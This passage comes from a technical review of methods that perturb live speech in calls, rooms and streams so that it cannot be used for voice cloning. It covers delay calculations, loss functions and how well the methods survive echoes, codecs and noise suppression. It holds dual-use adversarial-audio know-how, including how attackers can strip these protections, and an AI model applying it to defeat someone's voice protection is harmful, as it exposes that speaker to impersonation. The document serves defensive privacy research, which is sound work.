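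The filter also changes a given voice consistently. When the database held filtered recordings instead of clean ones, the first model recognised 78% of filtered speech. An eavesdropper who collects several filtered calls could therefore link them to each other without knowing who the speaker is.

### V-Cloak's two-second blocks

In *V-Cloak*, Deng, Teng and colleagues (2022) use a different kind of network, which takes in a waveform and outputs the disguised version in a single pass. They trained it on 1,251 speakers, with one loss term for disguising the voice and others for keeping the words intelligible and hiding the noise beneath the speech. Like VoiceBlock, the network works for new speakers without retraining. The user can also choose a target speaker and limit the size of the change for each recording.

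V-Cloak's real-time coefficient of 0.011 makes it look ideal for calls. But the network takes in 41,641 samples at a time and returns only 32,089. At 16,000 samples a second, the usual rate for its English test recordings, it needs 2.6 seconds of sound to produce 2 seconds of output. The extra 0.6 seconds is context for the edges of the block. If half of it comes after the block, as is usual in this type of network, the delay is:

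2.0 seconds for the block + 0.3 for the later context + 0.02 for computing = about 2.3 seconds.

Computing accounts for 1% of that, so a faster processor would make no noticeable difference. Shorter blocks would help, but the 300 milliseconds of later context would remain and, with a mobile network's 80 milliseconds, would use up nearly all of the 400-millisecond limit.

Deng and colleagues tested the disguised speech on five speaker verification systems. On average, the systems failed to match 94% of the recordings to the speaker, and the equal error rate was 46%, close to the 50% of random guessing. An attacker who also has V-Cloak can match speech to speakers more accurately by comparing the disguised speech with other recordings put through the same network. This lowered the equal error rate to 27%, or to 43% if the speaker had used a target voice unknown to the attacker.

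### Recognition is a poor guide to cloning

All these figures describe the altered speech, not clones made from it. A change that stops a verification model from recognizing the speaker may have little effect on a cloning model, which can then reproduce the voice well enough to pass verification.

This seems to have happened with V-Cloak. Deng and colleagues trained it against the verification model ECAPA-TDNN, yet in the Enkidu tests that model rejected only 14.7% of English clones made from V-Cloak's output. Those tests were small, but the contrast with a 94% mismatch rate is hard to explain by chance.

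By contrast, VSMask disrupted clones much more than it disrupted the protected speech, because Wang and colleagues had trained it against the cloning model's encoder. VoiceBlock might therefore do better or worse against cloning than its recognition results suggest, but O'Reilly and colleagues didn't test this.

Both designs could in principle use a cloning model's encoder in training, with VSMask's objective in place of their own. Deng and colleagues suggest something similar as future work. A VoiceBlock retrained this way would be attractive for calls because it needs neither a forecast nor a graphics processor.

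### SpeechShield's search in compressed audio

SpeechShield aims to prevent cloning directly. It runs a short version of PGD on each segment of speech instead of making a single pass through a trained network. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tunes a text-to-speech model on protected recordings. They want the clone to be garbled as well as unlike the speaker, so their main measure is the clone's word error rate.

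PGD normally adjusts every sample of the waveform, or about 82,000 numbers for a 3.4-second clip at 24,000 samples a second. SpeechShield first uses an encoder network to compress the speech into a much smaller set of numbers, y. It then adds the perturbation δ to y, and a decoder turns y + δ back into sound. The decoder also handles phase, which VSMask cannot control.

Each step updates the perturbation as follows:

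δ ← clip(δ − α · gradient of [w₁ · acoustic loss + w₂ · fitting loss + w₃ · quality loss], −ε, ε)

This is the earlier PGD rule, except that it uses the gradient instead of only its sign. The step size α is 0.001, the limit ε is 0.3, and the w's are weights. To compute the losses, the software decodes the protected speech and runs a surrogate text-to-speech model, BERT-VITS2, on both the clean and protected versions.

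The surrogate also needs a transcript of the speech. Liu and colleagues used a dataset that includes transcripts, but a live system would have to transcribe each segment first, which would add to the delay.

The quality loss keeps the protected speech intelligible. The fitting loss compares how closely the surrogate reproduces its two inputs:

fitting loss = distance(protected speech, its clone) − distance(clean speech, its clone)

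It is low when the surrogate copies the protected speech, including the noise, more faithfully than it copies the clean speech. A model that the attacker fine-tunes on such recordings should then learn the perturbation as if it were part of the voice.

### The harmonic and flatness losses

Liu and colleagues apply the acoustic loss to the surrogate's clone of the protected speech. The loss is the sum of two parts, both of which concern the harmonics of the voice. When someone speaks a vowel at a pitch of 120 hertz, most of the energy lies at 120, 240, 360 hertz and so on, and the balance between these frequencies gives the voice much of its character.

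harmonic loss = −log[(1/T) · Σₜ Σₖ M(k · fₜ, t)], with k from 1 to 6

T is the number of frames, fₜ is the estimated pitch in frame t, and M is the strength of the sound at a given frequency and frame. The inner sum adds up the strengths of the first six harmonics. Pitch detectors usually pick the best candidate pitch, which provides no useful gradient. SpeechShield takes a weighted average of all candidates, so a small change in the sound produces a small change in the estimate.

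Liu and colleagues say this loss is meant both to inject energy into the harmonics and to destroy their energy. The formula supports the first description, because the loss falls as the energy rises.

flatness loss = (1/T) · Σₜ [1 − G(t)/A(t)]

G(t) is the geometric mean of the strengths of all the frequencies in frame t, and A(t) is their ordinary average. For example, if a frame has only two frequencies, with strengths 9 and 1, the geometric mean is 3 and the average is 5, so the frame's loss is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If both strengths are 5, both means are 5 and the loss is 0. Minimising this loss fills the gaps between harmonics with noise, making the harmonics stand out less.

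### A head start for each speaker

The biggest saving comes from where the search begins. PGD usually starts from random noise, whereas SpeechShield starts from a perturbation s that it has prepared for the speaker. It learns s with a version of Reptile, an algorithm for finding a starting point from which a few steps are enough to adapt to a new task. Here, each recording of the speaker is a task:

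1. Start from the current s and run 180 steps of PGD on each recording in a batch. This gives a finished perturbation δⱼ for each recording j.
2. Move s part of the way towards the average of these perturbations: s ← s + η · average(δⱼ − s).
3. Repeat with the next batch.

Suppose s is a single number, currently 0, and PGD on three recordings ends at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The average is 0.2, so with η = 0.5 the new s is 0.1. Over many batches, s settles near the middle of the perturbations that suit this speaker, so each new segment needs only a small correction.

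All this preparation happens before the call. At the speed measured in Liu and colleagues' timing test, 180 steps would take nearly a minute for a short recording, so the preparation could well take hours if the software handles recordings one at a time.

### Seven steps in 1.9 seconds

For the timing test, Liu and colleagues divided clips into three groups by length. They counted the steps each method needed to reach a word error rate of at least 90% in the clones and a similarity of at most 0.15. The perturbation could have up to about twice the energy of the speech. They ran all the computing on an A800, a data-centre graphics processor. The last column below adds the waiting time to the computing time.

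| Average clip | SpeechShield steps | SpeechShield coefficient | SafeSpeech steps | SafeSpeech coefficient | Delay with SpeechShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 s | 7 | 0.56 | 110 | 6.27 | 3.4 + 1.9 = 5.3 s |
| 7.8 s | 9 | 0.40 | 125 | 3.37 | 7.8 + 3.1 = 10.9 s |
| 9.8 s | 12 | 0.46 | 160 | 5.61 | 9.8 + 4.5 = 14.3 s |

SpeechShield is 8 to 12 times as fast as SafeSpeech. Liu and colleagues conclude that strong protection within two seconds is suitable for streaming, but the two seconds don't include the wait for the speech itself. The longer clips have better coefficients but much longer delays.

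Most internet streams already run 10 to 45 seconds behind, so many broadcasters could tolerate another five seconds of delay. But they would need powerful hardware, because at a coefficient of 0.56, a processor just 1.8 times slower than the A800 could not keep up.

Two stripped-down versions of SpeechShield show that almost all of the speed-up comes from work done before the call. Without the prepared start or the compressed representation, the shortest clips needed 100 steps and the coefficient was 6.47. Compression alone cut the steps to 60, but each step took longer because it had to run the decoder, so the coefficient only fell to 5.48. Adding the prepared start lowered it to 0.56. On the longest clips, compression alone saved 1% of the time.

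### What shorter segments cost

To reduce the delay, the software has to work on shorter segments, take fewer steps, or both. Liu and colleagues also tested a 0.9-second clip. The table compares that test with their main one, in which SpeechShield took ten steps on each full recording.

| Setting | Word error rate of clones | Similarity to the speaker | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recordings, 10 steps | 94.8% | 0.11 | Several seconds |
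| 0.9-second clip, 7 steps | 85% | Not given | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 s |
| 0.9-second clip, 5 steps | 75% | Not given | 0.9 + 0.65 = 1.55 s |
| Prepared start, no steps | 69.6% | 0.30 | Waiting time only |
| Random noise | 27.8% | 0.47 | None |

Five steps on the short clip take 0.65 seconds and raise the word error rate by only about five points over the prepared start alone. They may do more to lower the similarity score. With the prepared start alone, the average score is 0.30, above the usual verification threshold of 0.25, so many clones would pass as the speaker even though their words are garbled.

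Using a shorter segment also seems to weaken the protection, since the search has less speech to work with. On one speaker's full recordings, four to six steps gave word error rates of 85% to 89%, compared with 75% for five steps on the 0.9-second clip.

Even 1.55 seconds is almost four times the limit for a phone call, and there isn't much room to reduce it. A step takes about 0.27 seconds on a 3.4-second clip and 0.13 seconds on a 0.9-second clip. Making the clip nearly four times shorter only halves the time per step, so the coefficient gets worse. By rough extrapolation, five steps would take longer than the segment once segments are shorter than about half a second, which puts the minimum delay at around one second on an A800.

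This leaves only the version with no steps for conversation. It also uses a pattern prepared in advance, but adds it to compressed audio instead of the waveform. Its delay would depend mainly on how much speech the encoder and decoder need at a time.

These word error rates come from models fine-tuned on many protected recordings. An attacker could realistically do this to a streamer with hours of published speech, but someone cloning a voice from a single call would more likely use a zero-shot model. SpeechShield's standard perturbation did poorly in the only zero-shot test, which used a voice conversion model.

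### SafeSpeech's lightweight surrogate

SafeSpeech takes far more steps than SpeechShield, but it computes its perturbation from what the speaker has already said, without holding the voice back. It plays the perturbation over what the speaker says next, after a lead time that Zhang and colleagues put at 14 seconds.

Its method comes from research on "unlearnable" data. A model learns by correcting its errors, so if a perturbation makes the errors very small from the beginning, training has little left to correct. SafeSpeech chooses δ to make this quantity as small as possible:

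‖m(x + δ) − m(c)‖ + β · [KL(c, z) + ‖m(c) − m(z)‖] + γ · audibility

Here x is the original speech, c is the surrogate's clone of the protected speech, and z is random noise. The function m produces a mel-spectrogram, and the bars stand for the total difference between two mel-spectrograms. The first term makes the surrogate's output match the protected speech, so that the surrogate seems to have nothing left to learn. The second term pulls the clone towards random noise, using both the difference in spectrograms and KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Zhang and colleagues weight this term ten times as heavily as the first. The last term makes the perturbation harder to hear.

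The first term is also the main source of speed. BERT-VITS2's generator trains with eight losses, but Zhang and colleagues minimised only the spectrogram difference, which most generative speech models are trained to reduce in some form. Compared with minimising all eight, this cut the time for one recording from 10.3 to 4.0 seconds and made the clones harder to understand, raising the word error rate from 72% to 82%.

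The live version also replaces BERT-VITS2 with a lighter surrogate, MB-iSTFT-VITS, which has 81 million parameters instead of 105 million. It generates the final sound with less computation by producing spectrograms for several frequency ranges and converting them with a standard mathematical transform. While the loudspeaker plays one perturbation, the computer makes the next from recent speech, so protection is continuous after the initial wait.

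Protection is weaker because each perturbation is applied to speech it was not computed for. When Zhang and colleagues reused one perturbation across a speaker's recordings, clones from MB-iSTFT-VITS had a word error rate of 72%. The rate was 95% with a separate perturbation for each recording and 21% with clean recordings. The comparison isn't exact, because the separate perturbations came from the heavier surrogate, but the loss is similar to SpeechShield's when it uses the prepared start without any steps. In both cases, a perturbation made for the speaker gives a word error rate of roughly 70%, and fitting it to the particular speech adds about 25 points.

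### Silence-the-Mimic

The newest method in this group, from *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026), seeks speed in a different way. Xu observes that earlier methods spend much of their time balancing protection against sound quality. AntiFake, for example, optimizes for these two competing goals at every step, and its standard setting uses 1,000 steps.

Silence-the-Mimic preserves sound quality by setting a fixed limit on the perturbation. Before the search begins, a model of human hearing estimates the masking threshold for every frequency in every frame, which is the level below which louder parts of the speech hide other sounds. After each step, the software reduces the perturbation wherever it exceeds the threshold. Frequencies that listeners can't hear may change freely up to the threshold, while audible ones may change only slightly. The gradient is then used only to move the speaker embedding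 towards a target speaker's.

With this limit, 80 steps are enough. Xu tested the method on four cloning models with an A100 graphics processor. Each recording took 1.0 to 4.0 seconds, depending on the model, compared with 38 to 58 seconds for AntiFake and 31 to 156 seconds for another method, VoiceGuard. The headline speed-up of 45.3 times is the largest difference, measured with the voice conversion model QuickVC.

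Most of this speedup comes from taking fewer steps. When AntiFake also ran for 80 steps, Silence-the-Mimic was only 1.6 times as fast on average, though speech protected by Silence-the-Mimic scored much better for noise.

In white-box tests, the protection was strong on three of the four models, with ECAPA-TDNN rejecting 95% to 99.6% of the clones. It rejected 66% of the clones from the fourth, TriAAN-VC. On ElevenLabs, which Xu could attack only through surrogates, the average rejection rate was 71.5%, ten percentage points below AntiFake's.

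Silence-the-Mimic currently processes a complete recording before publication, so it isn't a streaming method. Xu also assumes that the attacker cannot record the speaker directly, which rules out the usual threat to calls and meetings. The test recordings were single sentences, which typically last a few seconds. If a live system treated each sentence as a block, the delay would be the length of the sentence plus one to four seconds, about the same as SpeechShield's. That could suit a one-way broadcast but not a conversation.

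Each of its steps takes only about 0.03 seconds, though, compared with 0.27 for SpeechShield on similar hardware, because only the speaker encoder has to run and not a complete text-to-speech model. A prepared start cut SpeechShield's steps from 60 to 7 on short clips. If it had the same effect here, the computing time would drop to between about 0.1 and 0.5 seconds per sentence. Nobody appears to have tried this combination, and the software would still have to wait for enough speech to fill each block.

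## Getting the perturbation into the recording

A perturbation protects a voice only if it ends up in the recording an attacker uses. In a room, a loudspeaker can play it while the person talks, so a hidden phone picks up both sounds. In a call, meeting or stream, software can change the microphone signal before it leaves the device. A loudspeaker works only with methods that add sound, such as VSMask, Enkidu and SafeSpeech, not with filters like LiveMask and VoiceBlock.

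### What a recorder in the room picks up

In a digital test, the cloning model receives x + δ, the speech plus the perturbation. A phone on the other side of a table receives something less tidy:

recording = x ∗ h₁ + δ′ ∗ h₂ + n

Here ∗ is convolution, h₁ is the room's response between the speaker's mouth and the phone, and h₂ is its response between the loudspeaker and the phone. δ′ is the perturbation, possibly a little early or late, and n is background noise.

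Distance affects how loud the perturbation is compared with the voice. In open air, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The table applies this rule to the levels in the VSMask room test, assuming they are the levels one metre away. The levels are in dBA, a decibel scale weighted to match human hearing.

| Position of the phone | Voice | Perturbation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
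| 1 m from both | 75 dBA | 50 dBA | 25 dB |
| 0.5 m from the person, 1 m from the loudspeaker | 81 dBA | 50 dBA | 31 dB |
| 1 m from the person, 0.5 m from the loudspeaker | 75 dBA | 56 dBA | 19 dB |
| 5 m from both | 61 dBA | 36 dBA | 25 dB |

Moving the phone from the first position to the second cuts the perturbation's energy, relative to the voice, to a quarter. A defender who doesn't know where the recorder is should therefore keep the loudspeaker close to their mouth, so that the recorder is about equally far from both wherever it is. At five metres the gap is back to 25 decibels, but the perturbation is quieter than the background noise of an ordinary quiet room. Indoors, echoes keep the sound level up, so the real differences are smaller than those in the table.

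Echoes also change the perturbation itself. It starts from a different place than the voice and bounces off different surfaces, so some frequencies arrive stronger than intended and others weaker. In their paper on ClearMask, Wang and colleagues explain that attackers who play adversarial audio to a device measure the room's response between the exact positions of the loudspeaker and the microphone, then correct for it. A defender can't do this for a phone they don't know about.

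Timing errors come from both the room and the equipment. Sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel a metre. If the loudspeaker is 50 centimetres from the speaker's mouth, the relative timing of the voice and the perturbation can shift by up to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on where the phone is. That is more than a full cycle of a 1,000-hertz tone, so the defender can't control how the peaks of the two sounds line up. But it is only about an eighth of one frame in VSMask's spectrogram, so the perturbation still coincides with the right speech sound.

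Equipment can cause much larger errors. A wireless loudspeaker may add a tenth of a second or more of delay, which would use up at least half of VSMask's spare time. Late perturbations also weakened Camouflage in the timing test by Chiquier and colleagues, though not severely.

A device that records while it plays picks up its own perturbation, which becomes part of the input for the next one. In the SafeSpeech room test, Zhang and colleagues denoised the laptop's recording and adjusted its volume before computing a perturbation, which should reduce this problem.

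### VSMask in one quiet room

Wang and colleagues added two filters to VSMask for use in a room. A band-pass filter limits the perturbation to frequencies between 500 and 4,000 hertz, excluding those they consider vulnerable when travelling through air. A room-response filter reduces distortion from echoes, but they say it needs redesigning for each new environment and do not explain how an ordinary user would do that.

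Both remedies have drawbacks. The band includes 1,600 to 4,000 hertz, where hearing is most sensitive and the digital version of VSMask makes smaller changes. The room-response filter has to suit the phone's position as well as the room, so it may fit badly if the eavesdropper sits somewhere unexpected.

To test VSMask, Wang and colleagues had someone read sentences aloud at about 75 dBA in a quiet room with 40 dBA of background noise. A laptop 50 centimetres away ran VSMask, and an iPhone one metre from both recorded the result. They then cloned the voice with AdaIN-VC.

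The VSMask paper reports that the perturbation at 46 dBA effectively disrupted the cloning and left the speech intelligible. At 50 dBA, the attack success rate was 0%. With white noise at the same volume, most of the clones still passed speaker verification.

At 50 dBA, the perturbation had only about 0.3% of the energy of the speech, but the speech was at 75 dBA, which is loud for a voice. Wang and colleagues played speech at about 60 dBA in their listening test. If only the gap between voice and perturbation matters, a 35 dBA perturbation would be enough to protect a voice at that level, and it would be quieter than the room. If the perturbation also has to stand out from the background noise, a normal speaking voice would need a smaller gap, and people in the room would notice the perturbation more. A test with a quieter voice would show which is true.

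The result is encouraging but narrow, because it comes from one room, one phone position and a cloning model the defender had trained against. Wang and colleagues do not say how many clones they made or how VSMask performs without the two filters. They note that results may differ elsewhere, and that background noise above 50 dBA makes clones worse even without protection. They also warn that an eavesdropper with several microphones might cancel the perturbation, and suggest using several loudspeakers to make that harder.

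### SafeSpeech against three newer models

SafeSpeech's test was harder in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues cloned the voice with models other than their surrogate. In each test, a volunteer read aloud for ten minutes in a very quiet room (22 dBA of background noise) while a loudspeaker played the perturbation and an Android phone recorded from 50 centimetres away. Zhang and colleagues then tried to clone the voice from the recordings with FishSpeech, XTTS and F5-TTS, which can all clone from a short sample.

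With the perturbation at 40 dBA, SafeSpeech protected the voice against FishSpeech and XTTS but not F5-TTS. At 50 dBA, it worked against all three and did better than random noise. The FishSpeech clones had an average similarity of 0.215 to the real voice, which is below the usual threshold of 0.25 but close enough that some individual clones may have passed.

The digital tests gave no reason to expect that F5-TTS would be the exception. When Zhang and colleagues added perturbations directly to audio files, the similarity of F5-TTS clones fell from 0.885 to 0.094. FishSpeech was the most resistant, at 0.301. In the room, however, FishSpeech failed at a volume where F5-TTS still worked. The live test used a lighter surrogate and the room added echoes, and it is hard to tell which made the difference. Either way, a perturbation that works against a model in digital tests may not work against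 the same model in a room.

Zhang and colleagues do not use a room-response filter. They argue that a room is just another way of transforming the audio, and that SafeSpeech withstands many such transformations. If so, VSMask's filter may not be essential, at least in a small, quiet room. They do not report how loudly the volunteer spoke, so readers cannot compare the gap between voice and perturbation with the 25-decibel gap in the VSMask test.

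### Loudspeaker tests that answer other questions

Camouflage came first. Chiquier and colleagues recorded a person speaking in two places while a loudspeaker played the perturbation, but they show only some of the resulting transcripts and give no error rate. They left room echoes out of the training because speech recognisers already fail when echoes are strong. That reasoning may not apply to cloning, since a recording can be too echoey to transcribe well and still reveal what the voice sounds like.

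In their digital tests, the word error rate rose steadily as the perturbation got louder, until the perturbation reached about 2% of the speech's peak amplitude, two and a half times the standard setting.

For SpeechShield's loudspeaker test, Liu and colleagues report that they played ordinary recordings, captured them with a microphone 30 to 45 centimetres away, and only then computed the perturbation. The perturbation therefore never travelled through the air, although they write in their description of the equipment that they played "perturbed voices" through the loudspeakers. The clones were very poor, with word error rates between 96% and 102%. The test is useful evidence for calls because it shows that SpeechShield can protect speech recorded with ordinary microphones, including those in a pair of earbuds with noise reduction.

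Playing SpeechShield's perturbation into a room would be impractical in any case. The perturbation had about 1.8 times the energy of the speech in this test, so a loudspeaker might have to play it louder than the person speaks.

Jin and colleagues sent perturbations through the air with AudioShield, which protects speech against transcription. They played ten protected recordings from a laptop to voice assistants on phones. The table shows how many of the ten were transcribed with more than half the characters wrong, taking the best of three attempts.

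| Voice assistant | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Amazon Alexa | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Apple Siri | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Protection weakened within half a metre, which Jin and colleagues attribute to background noise. This set-up was easier than a live one because the same loudspeaker played the voice and the perturbation, so the two stayed perfectly aligned and went through the same echoes.

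Another approach is to jam nearby recorders with ultrasound. People can't hear it, but microphones distort it slightly, which creates audible noise in the recording. In *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2024) made this noise resemble speech sounds so that it would be harder to remove, while still letting authorised devices record. Accuracy fell below 50% on every speech recogniser they tried. They did not test cloning. Chiquier and colleagues point out that a microphone designed to filter out ultrasound would defeat the jamming.

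### Inside a call

Protecting a call avoids the problems of the room, because the software can combine the voice and the perturbation exactly. The usual tool is a virtual sound card, a program that other software treats as a microphone. Jin and colleagues used one for AudioShield, and Liu and colleagues suggest the same for SpeechShield. The sound then passes through these steps:

1. The real microphone captures the voice, and the device may reduce noise and echo.
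2. The protection software changes the signal.
3. The virtual microphone passes the result to the call program.
4. The call program may clean up the sound again, then converts it to its own sampling rate, compresses it and sends it in packets.
5. The other person's device fills in any missing packets and turns the data back into sound, which an attacker can record.

Most tests give the cloning model the output of step 2, but an attacker on the call has only the output of step 5. Everything in steps 4 and 5 can remove the perturbation, but processing in step 1 cannot because it happens before the perturbation exists.

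#### Noise suppression

Noise suppression is probably the greatest risk, because it is designed to keep speech and remove everything else. *SceneGuard* (2025), a paper on protecting voices with audible background noise, warns that ordinary speech enhancement can greatly weaken inaudible perturbations. Attackers use similar software to remove the protection deliberately, but in a call noise suppression may run without anyone intending that effect.

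A steady loop of noise is especially vulnerable to noise suppression because it continues during pauses in speech, when the software can easily measure it. LiveMask and VoiceBlock change the voice itself, which leaves less for a noise suppressor to remove. Some call programs let the user switch noise suppression off, but then the other people on the call hear more of the real background noise.

#### Echo cancellation

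Echo cancellation stops people on a call from hearing their own voices come back. The software takes the signal sent to the loudspeaker, estimates how it sounds at the microphone, and subtracts it. If a laptop plays a perturbation into the room during a call, the call program may remove it from the outgoing sound. Wang and colleagues mention this as an advantage of VSMask, because a phone could cancel the perturbation and still recognise its owner's voice commands. But a loudspeaker might then protect against a phone recording on the table and leave the call itself unprotected. Someone who wants to protect both would also have to add a perturbation to the call's outgoing audio.

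Protection software could also interfere with echo cancellation. If the call program cancels echo after the protection has changed the signal, the protection will have changed the echo too. The canceller should be able to handle a fixed filter like LiveMask's, but VoiceBlock's filter changes over time, which could make the echo hard to predict. Cancelling the echo before applying the protection would be safer.

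#### Sampling rate

Digital audio can contain only frequencies up to half its sampling rate. A traditional telephone call uses 8,000 samples a second, so it removes any part of a perturbation above 4,000 hertz. The ClearMask paper shows that much of AntiFake's noise lies above that frequency and would be lost in such a call. VSMask's room version would lose little, because its band ends at 4,000 hertz.

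Wang and colleagues tested LiveMask at 8, 16, 24 and 48 kilohertz, using YourTTS to clone the voice. LiveMask worked best at 48 kilohertz, the rate they designed it for. At 16 kilohertz, verification still rejected more than 97% of the clones. They converted the existing room response to match the audio at each rate instead of designing a new one. This is a reasonable stand-in for a call that lowers the sampling rate after protection, because changing the rate and applying a fixed filter give almost the same result in either order.

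The cloning itself worked less well at 8 kilohertz, so a low similarity score at that rate is partly due to the poor sound. Measuring what the protection adds requires a comparison with unprotected speech at the same rate.

#### Compression

Calls use lossy codecs, which save data by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. This is a problem for any perturbation designed to be inaudible. *SceneGuard* explains that such perturbations tend to occupy high or faint frequencies, which codecs discard first. Silence-the-Mimic is an extreme case because it hides its changes beneath louder parts of the speech.

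Two teams tested their methods against MP3 compression and other common processing. The table shows results for voices cloned by fine-tuning models on the processed recordings.

| Processing after protection | SafeSpeech: word error rate | SafeSpeech: similarity | SpeechShield: word error rate | SpeechShield: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 0.204 | 96.8% | 0.18 |
| MP3 compression | 93.5% | 0.261 | 90.4% | 0.23 |
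| Lower sampling rate | 96.8% | 0.168 | 91.5% | 0.22 |
| Removing high frequencies | 98.1% | 0.252 | Not tested | Not tested |

SafeSpeech restored the original sampling rate afterwards, and SpeechShield used 14 kilohertz. MP3 compression weakened both methods only a little. The SafeSpeech clones averaged slightly above the usual similarity threshold, but their words remained garbled. By comparison, clones from clean recordings in the SafeSpeech tests had a word error rate of 24% and a similarity of about 0.6.

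These results don't contradict *SceneGuard*, because neither perturbation is inaudible. SpeechShield's is louder than the speech, so a codec can't discard it as detail that listeners won't hear. A fainter perturbation might survive compression less well.

MP3 compression is also a milder test than the compression used in calls. Phone and internet calls often use a few tens of kilobits per second or less, while MP3 music files commonly use more than a hundred. Neither team reports the bit rate it used.

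Many speech codecs, unlike MP3, describe each short stretch of speech with a filter that imitates the vocal tract, a technique called linear predictive coding. Wang and colleagues rebuilt VSMask's protected speech from a simple description of this kind. This did not bring the voice back: the clones had a similarity of 0.073, compared with 0.096 without this step. However, they did not put unprotected speech through the same process, so some of the low score may be due to the damage it does to any recording.

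No one appears to have published a test of protected speech sent through Opus (the codec used in most browser-based calls), a telephone codec, or a conferencing program. Such a test would be easy to run and would be more informative about live protection than another digital comparison.

#### Packet loss

When packets go missing, the receiving device fills the gap with sound based on what came before. This should rarely matter, because a call that loses 2% of its packets leaves only about 0.16 seconds of filled gaps in an eight-second sample. The replacement sound is also based on protected speech, so it may carry some of the perturbation.

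Devices may also stretch or shorten speech slightly to smooth out uneven delivery. SpeechShield's results suggest that this barely weakens the protection, at least for its own perturbation. Playing the protected recordings at 0.8 or 1.2 times normal speed lowered the clones' word error rate by less than five percentage points.

#### Several people at one microphone

SpeechShield assumes that only one person is speaking. Liu and colleagues warn that if the microphone also picks up other people, the software could apply the speaker's personal perturbation to everyone. They plan to separate the voices first, which would add computing time. VSMask and Enkidu have the same problem. A coworker who answers a question near the microphone would get a perturbation made for someone else, and it is unclear how much that would protect the coworker.

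### AudioShield on Zoom

AudioShield comes closest to a full test in a real call, although it concerns transcription rather than voice cloning. Jin and colleagues played ten clips from a Bluetooth loudspeaker 50 centimetres from a laptop. The laptop protected the sound as it arrived and passed it to Zoom through a virtual microphone, and a second laptop recorded the audio received at the other end.

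Across four commercial speech recognisers, the average success rate was 80% with Zoom and 87.5% without it. With ten clips, that is a difference of about 3 results out of 40, which could be chance. The share of wrong characters fell from 77% without Zoom to 67% with it. At least one kind of perturbation can therefore survive a real call program largely intact, but its 409-millisecond delay is too long for comfortable conversation.

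Listeners rated the sound 3.12 out of 5 before it passed through Zoom and 3.61 after. Different people may have given the two ratings, but Zoom might also have removed some of the audible noise. Jin and colleagues do not report whether Zoom's noise suppression was on.

The result may not carry over to cloning protection. AudioShield changes a compressed representation of the speech, as SpeechShield does, so its perturbation is closely tied to the voice. A perturbation added directly to the signal, like VSMask's or Enkidu's, might be easier for a call program to separate from the voice.

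The room and equipment also affect protection before the audio reaches the call program. Jin and colleagues tested AudioShield in a bedroom, a meeting room and outdoors, with three loudspeakers and two receiving devices. It protected between 2 and 10 out of 10 clips, depending on the combination and the recogniser. A user who changed rooms or microphones could get very different protection without any sign that something was wrong.

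### Who stays exposed

Live protection does not protect recordings that already exist. Someone who installs it today may have years of videos, podcasts and voicemail greetings online. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the original, unprotected speech, an assumption that is realistic only for people who have rarely been recorded.

The two routes also leave different recordings unprotected. A virtual microphone changes the audio sent to the call but not the sound in the room, so a phone on the desk still records the natural voice, as does the laptop of a colleague who has joined the same call from the next chair. Malicious software on the speaker's computer could also read the real microphone directly.

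Some scammers collect voice samples through ordinary mobile calls. These are also hard to protect, because phone operating systems generally don't let apps change the audio of calls made over the mobile network.

People who speak into somebody else's equipment, such as a lectern microphone or a conference system, can't install anything on it. For them, *Before the Mic* (2026) proposes EchoMask, an acoustic metamaterial (a structure whose shape alters the sound passing through it) that changes the voice before the microphone picks it up. EchoMask is designed for an attacker who controls the recording device and all its software but can't remove the structure while the person is speaking. It protects only the microphone it is fitted to, so a phone in the audience would still record the unaltered voice.

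## What listeners hear

A perturbation that reaches the recording also reaches everyone else on the call. A larger change to the sound can protect the speaker better by moving the speaker embedding further, but it is usually easier to hear. The size limit ε, the noise level and the weight on sound quality control this trade-off.

### Three measures of sound quality

Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) estimates how understandable speech is after processing. It compares short stretches of the processed and clean recordings, checking how closely the rise and fall of loudness matches in each frequency band. A perfect match scores 1, but the score isn't a percentage of words understood.

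A mean opinion score is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that listeners give a recording. Most papers on voice protection use software to predict this rating, usually from the processed recording alone. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which protects speech against synthesis systems based on large language models, treats scores above 3 as acceptable.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the change:

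signal-to-noise ratio = 10 · log₁₀(energy of speech / energy of difference), in decibels.

At 20 decibels the difference has a hundredth of the energy of the speech, and at 0 decibels the two are equal.

### How much quality protection costs

Xu measured the trade-off for AntiFake by varying the weight it gives to sound quality. The table shows results for the cloning model FreeVC, with ECAPA-TDNN used for verification.

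| Weight on sound quality | Clones rejected | Predicted opinion score | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times the main setting | 3.3% | 3.80 | 0.89 |
| Twice the main setting | 55.2% | 3.32 | 0.84 |
| Main setting | 77.6% | 3.22 | 0.81 |
| Half the main setting | 95.0% | 1.57 | 0.69 |

The last 17 percentage points of protection are the most expensive, costing more than one and a half points on the opinion scale.

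Making the noise louder doesn't always improve protection, though. When Feng and colleagues raised the noise level of Enkidu's pattern from the standard 0.4 to 1.0, its average deep protection rate against FastPitch fell from 70% to 63%, and STOI fell from 0.71 to 0.57. In *SceneGuard*, clearly audible background noise lowered the average similarity of zero-shot clones only from 0.618 to 0.588.

Better design can also improve the trade-off between protection and sound quality. With Silence-the-Mimic, 98.8% of FreeVC clones were rejected, and the protected speech had a predicted score of 3.80. That matches AntiFake's score when AntiFake gave almost no protection. Part of the difference comes from steering towards a target speaker. Xu found that the predicted score fell from 3.80 to 3.38 without one. Enkidu has no target speaker, so adding one might make it sound better too.

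### Why live methods have less room to hide noise

Silence-the-Mimic relies on masking, hiding its noise beneath louder parts of the speech. A strong vowel can cover a fair amount of noise but a pause covers none, so the software has to determine how much the speech can cover at the moment it adds the noise.

Wang and colleagues considered masking for VSMask but rejected it on the grounds that it requires the entire speech. It doesn't have to, because Xu's software calculates the masking threshold in frames of 32 milliseconds, and a system that delayed the voice briefly could do much the same. VSMask can't, because it chooses its perturbation 0.4 to 0.8 seconds ahead, before the speaker has made the sound that would mask it. If the perturbation is set for a vowel and the speaker pauses for breath instead, listeners will hear the noise.

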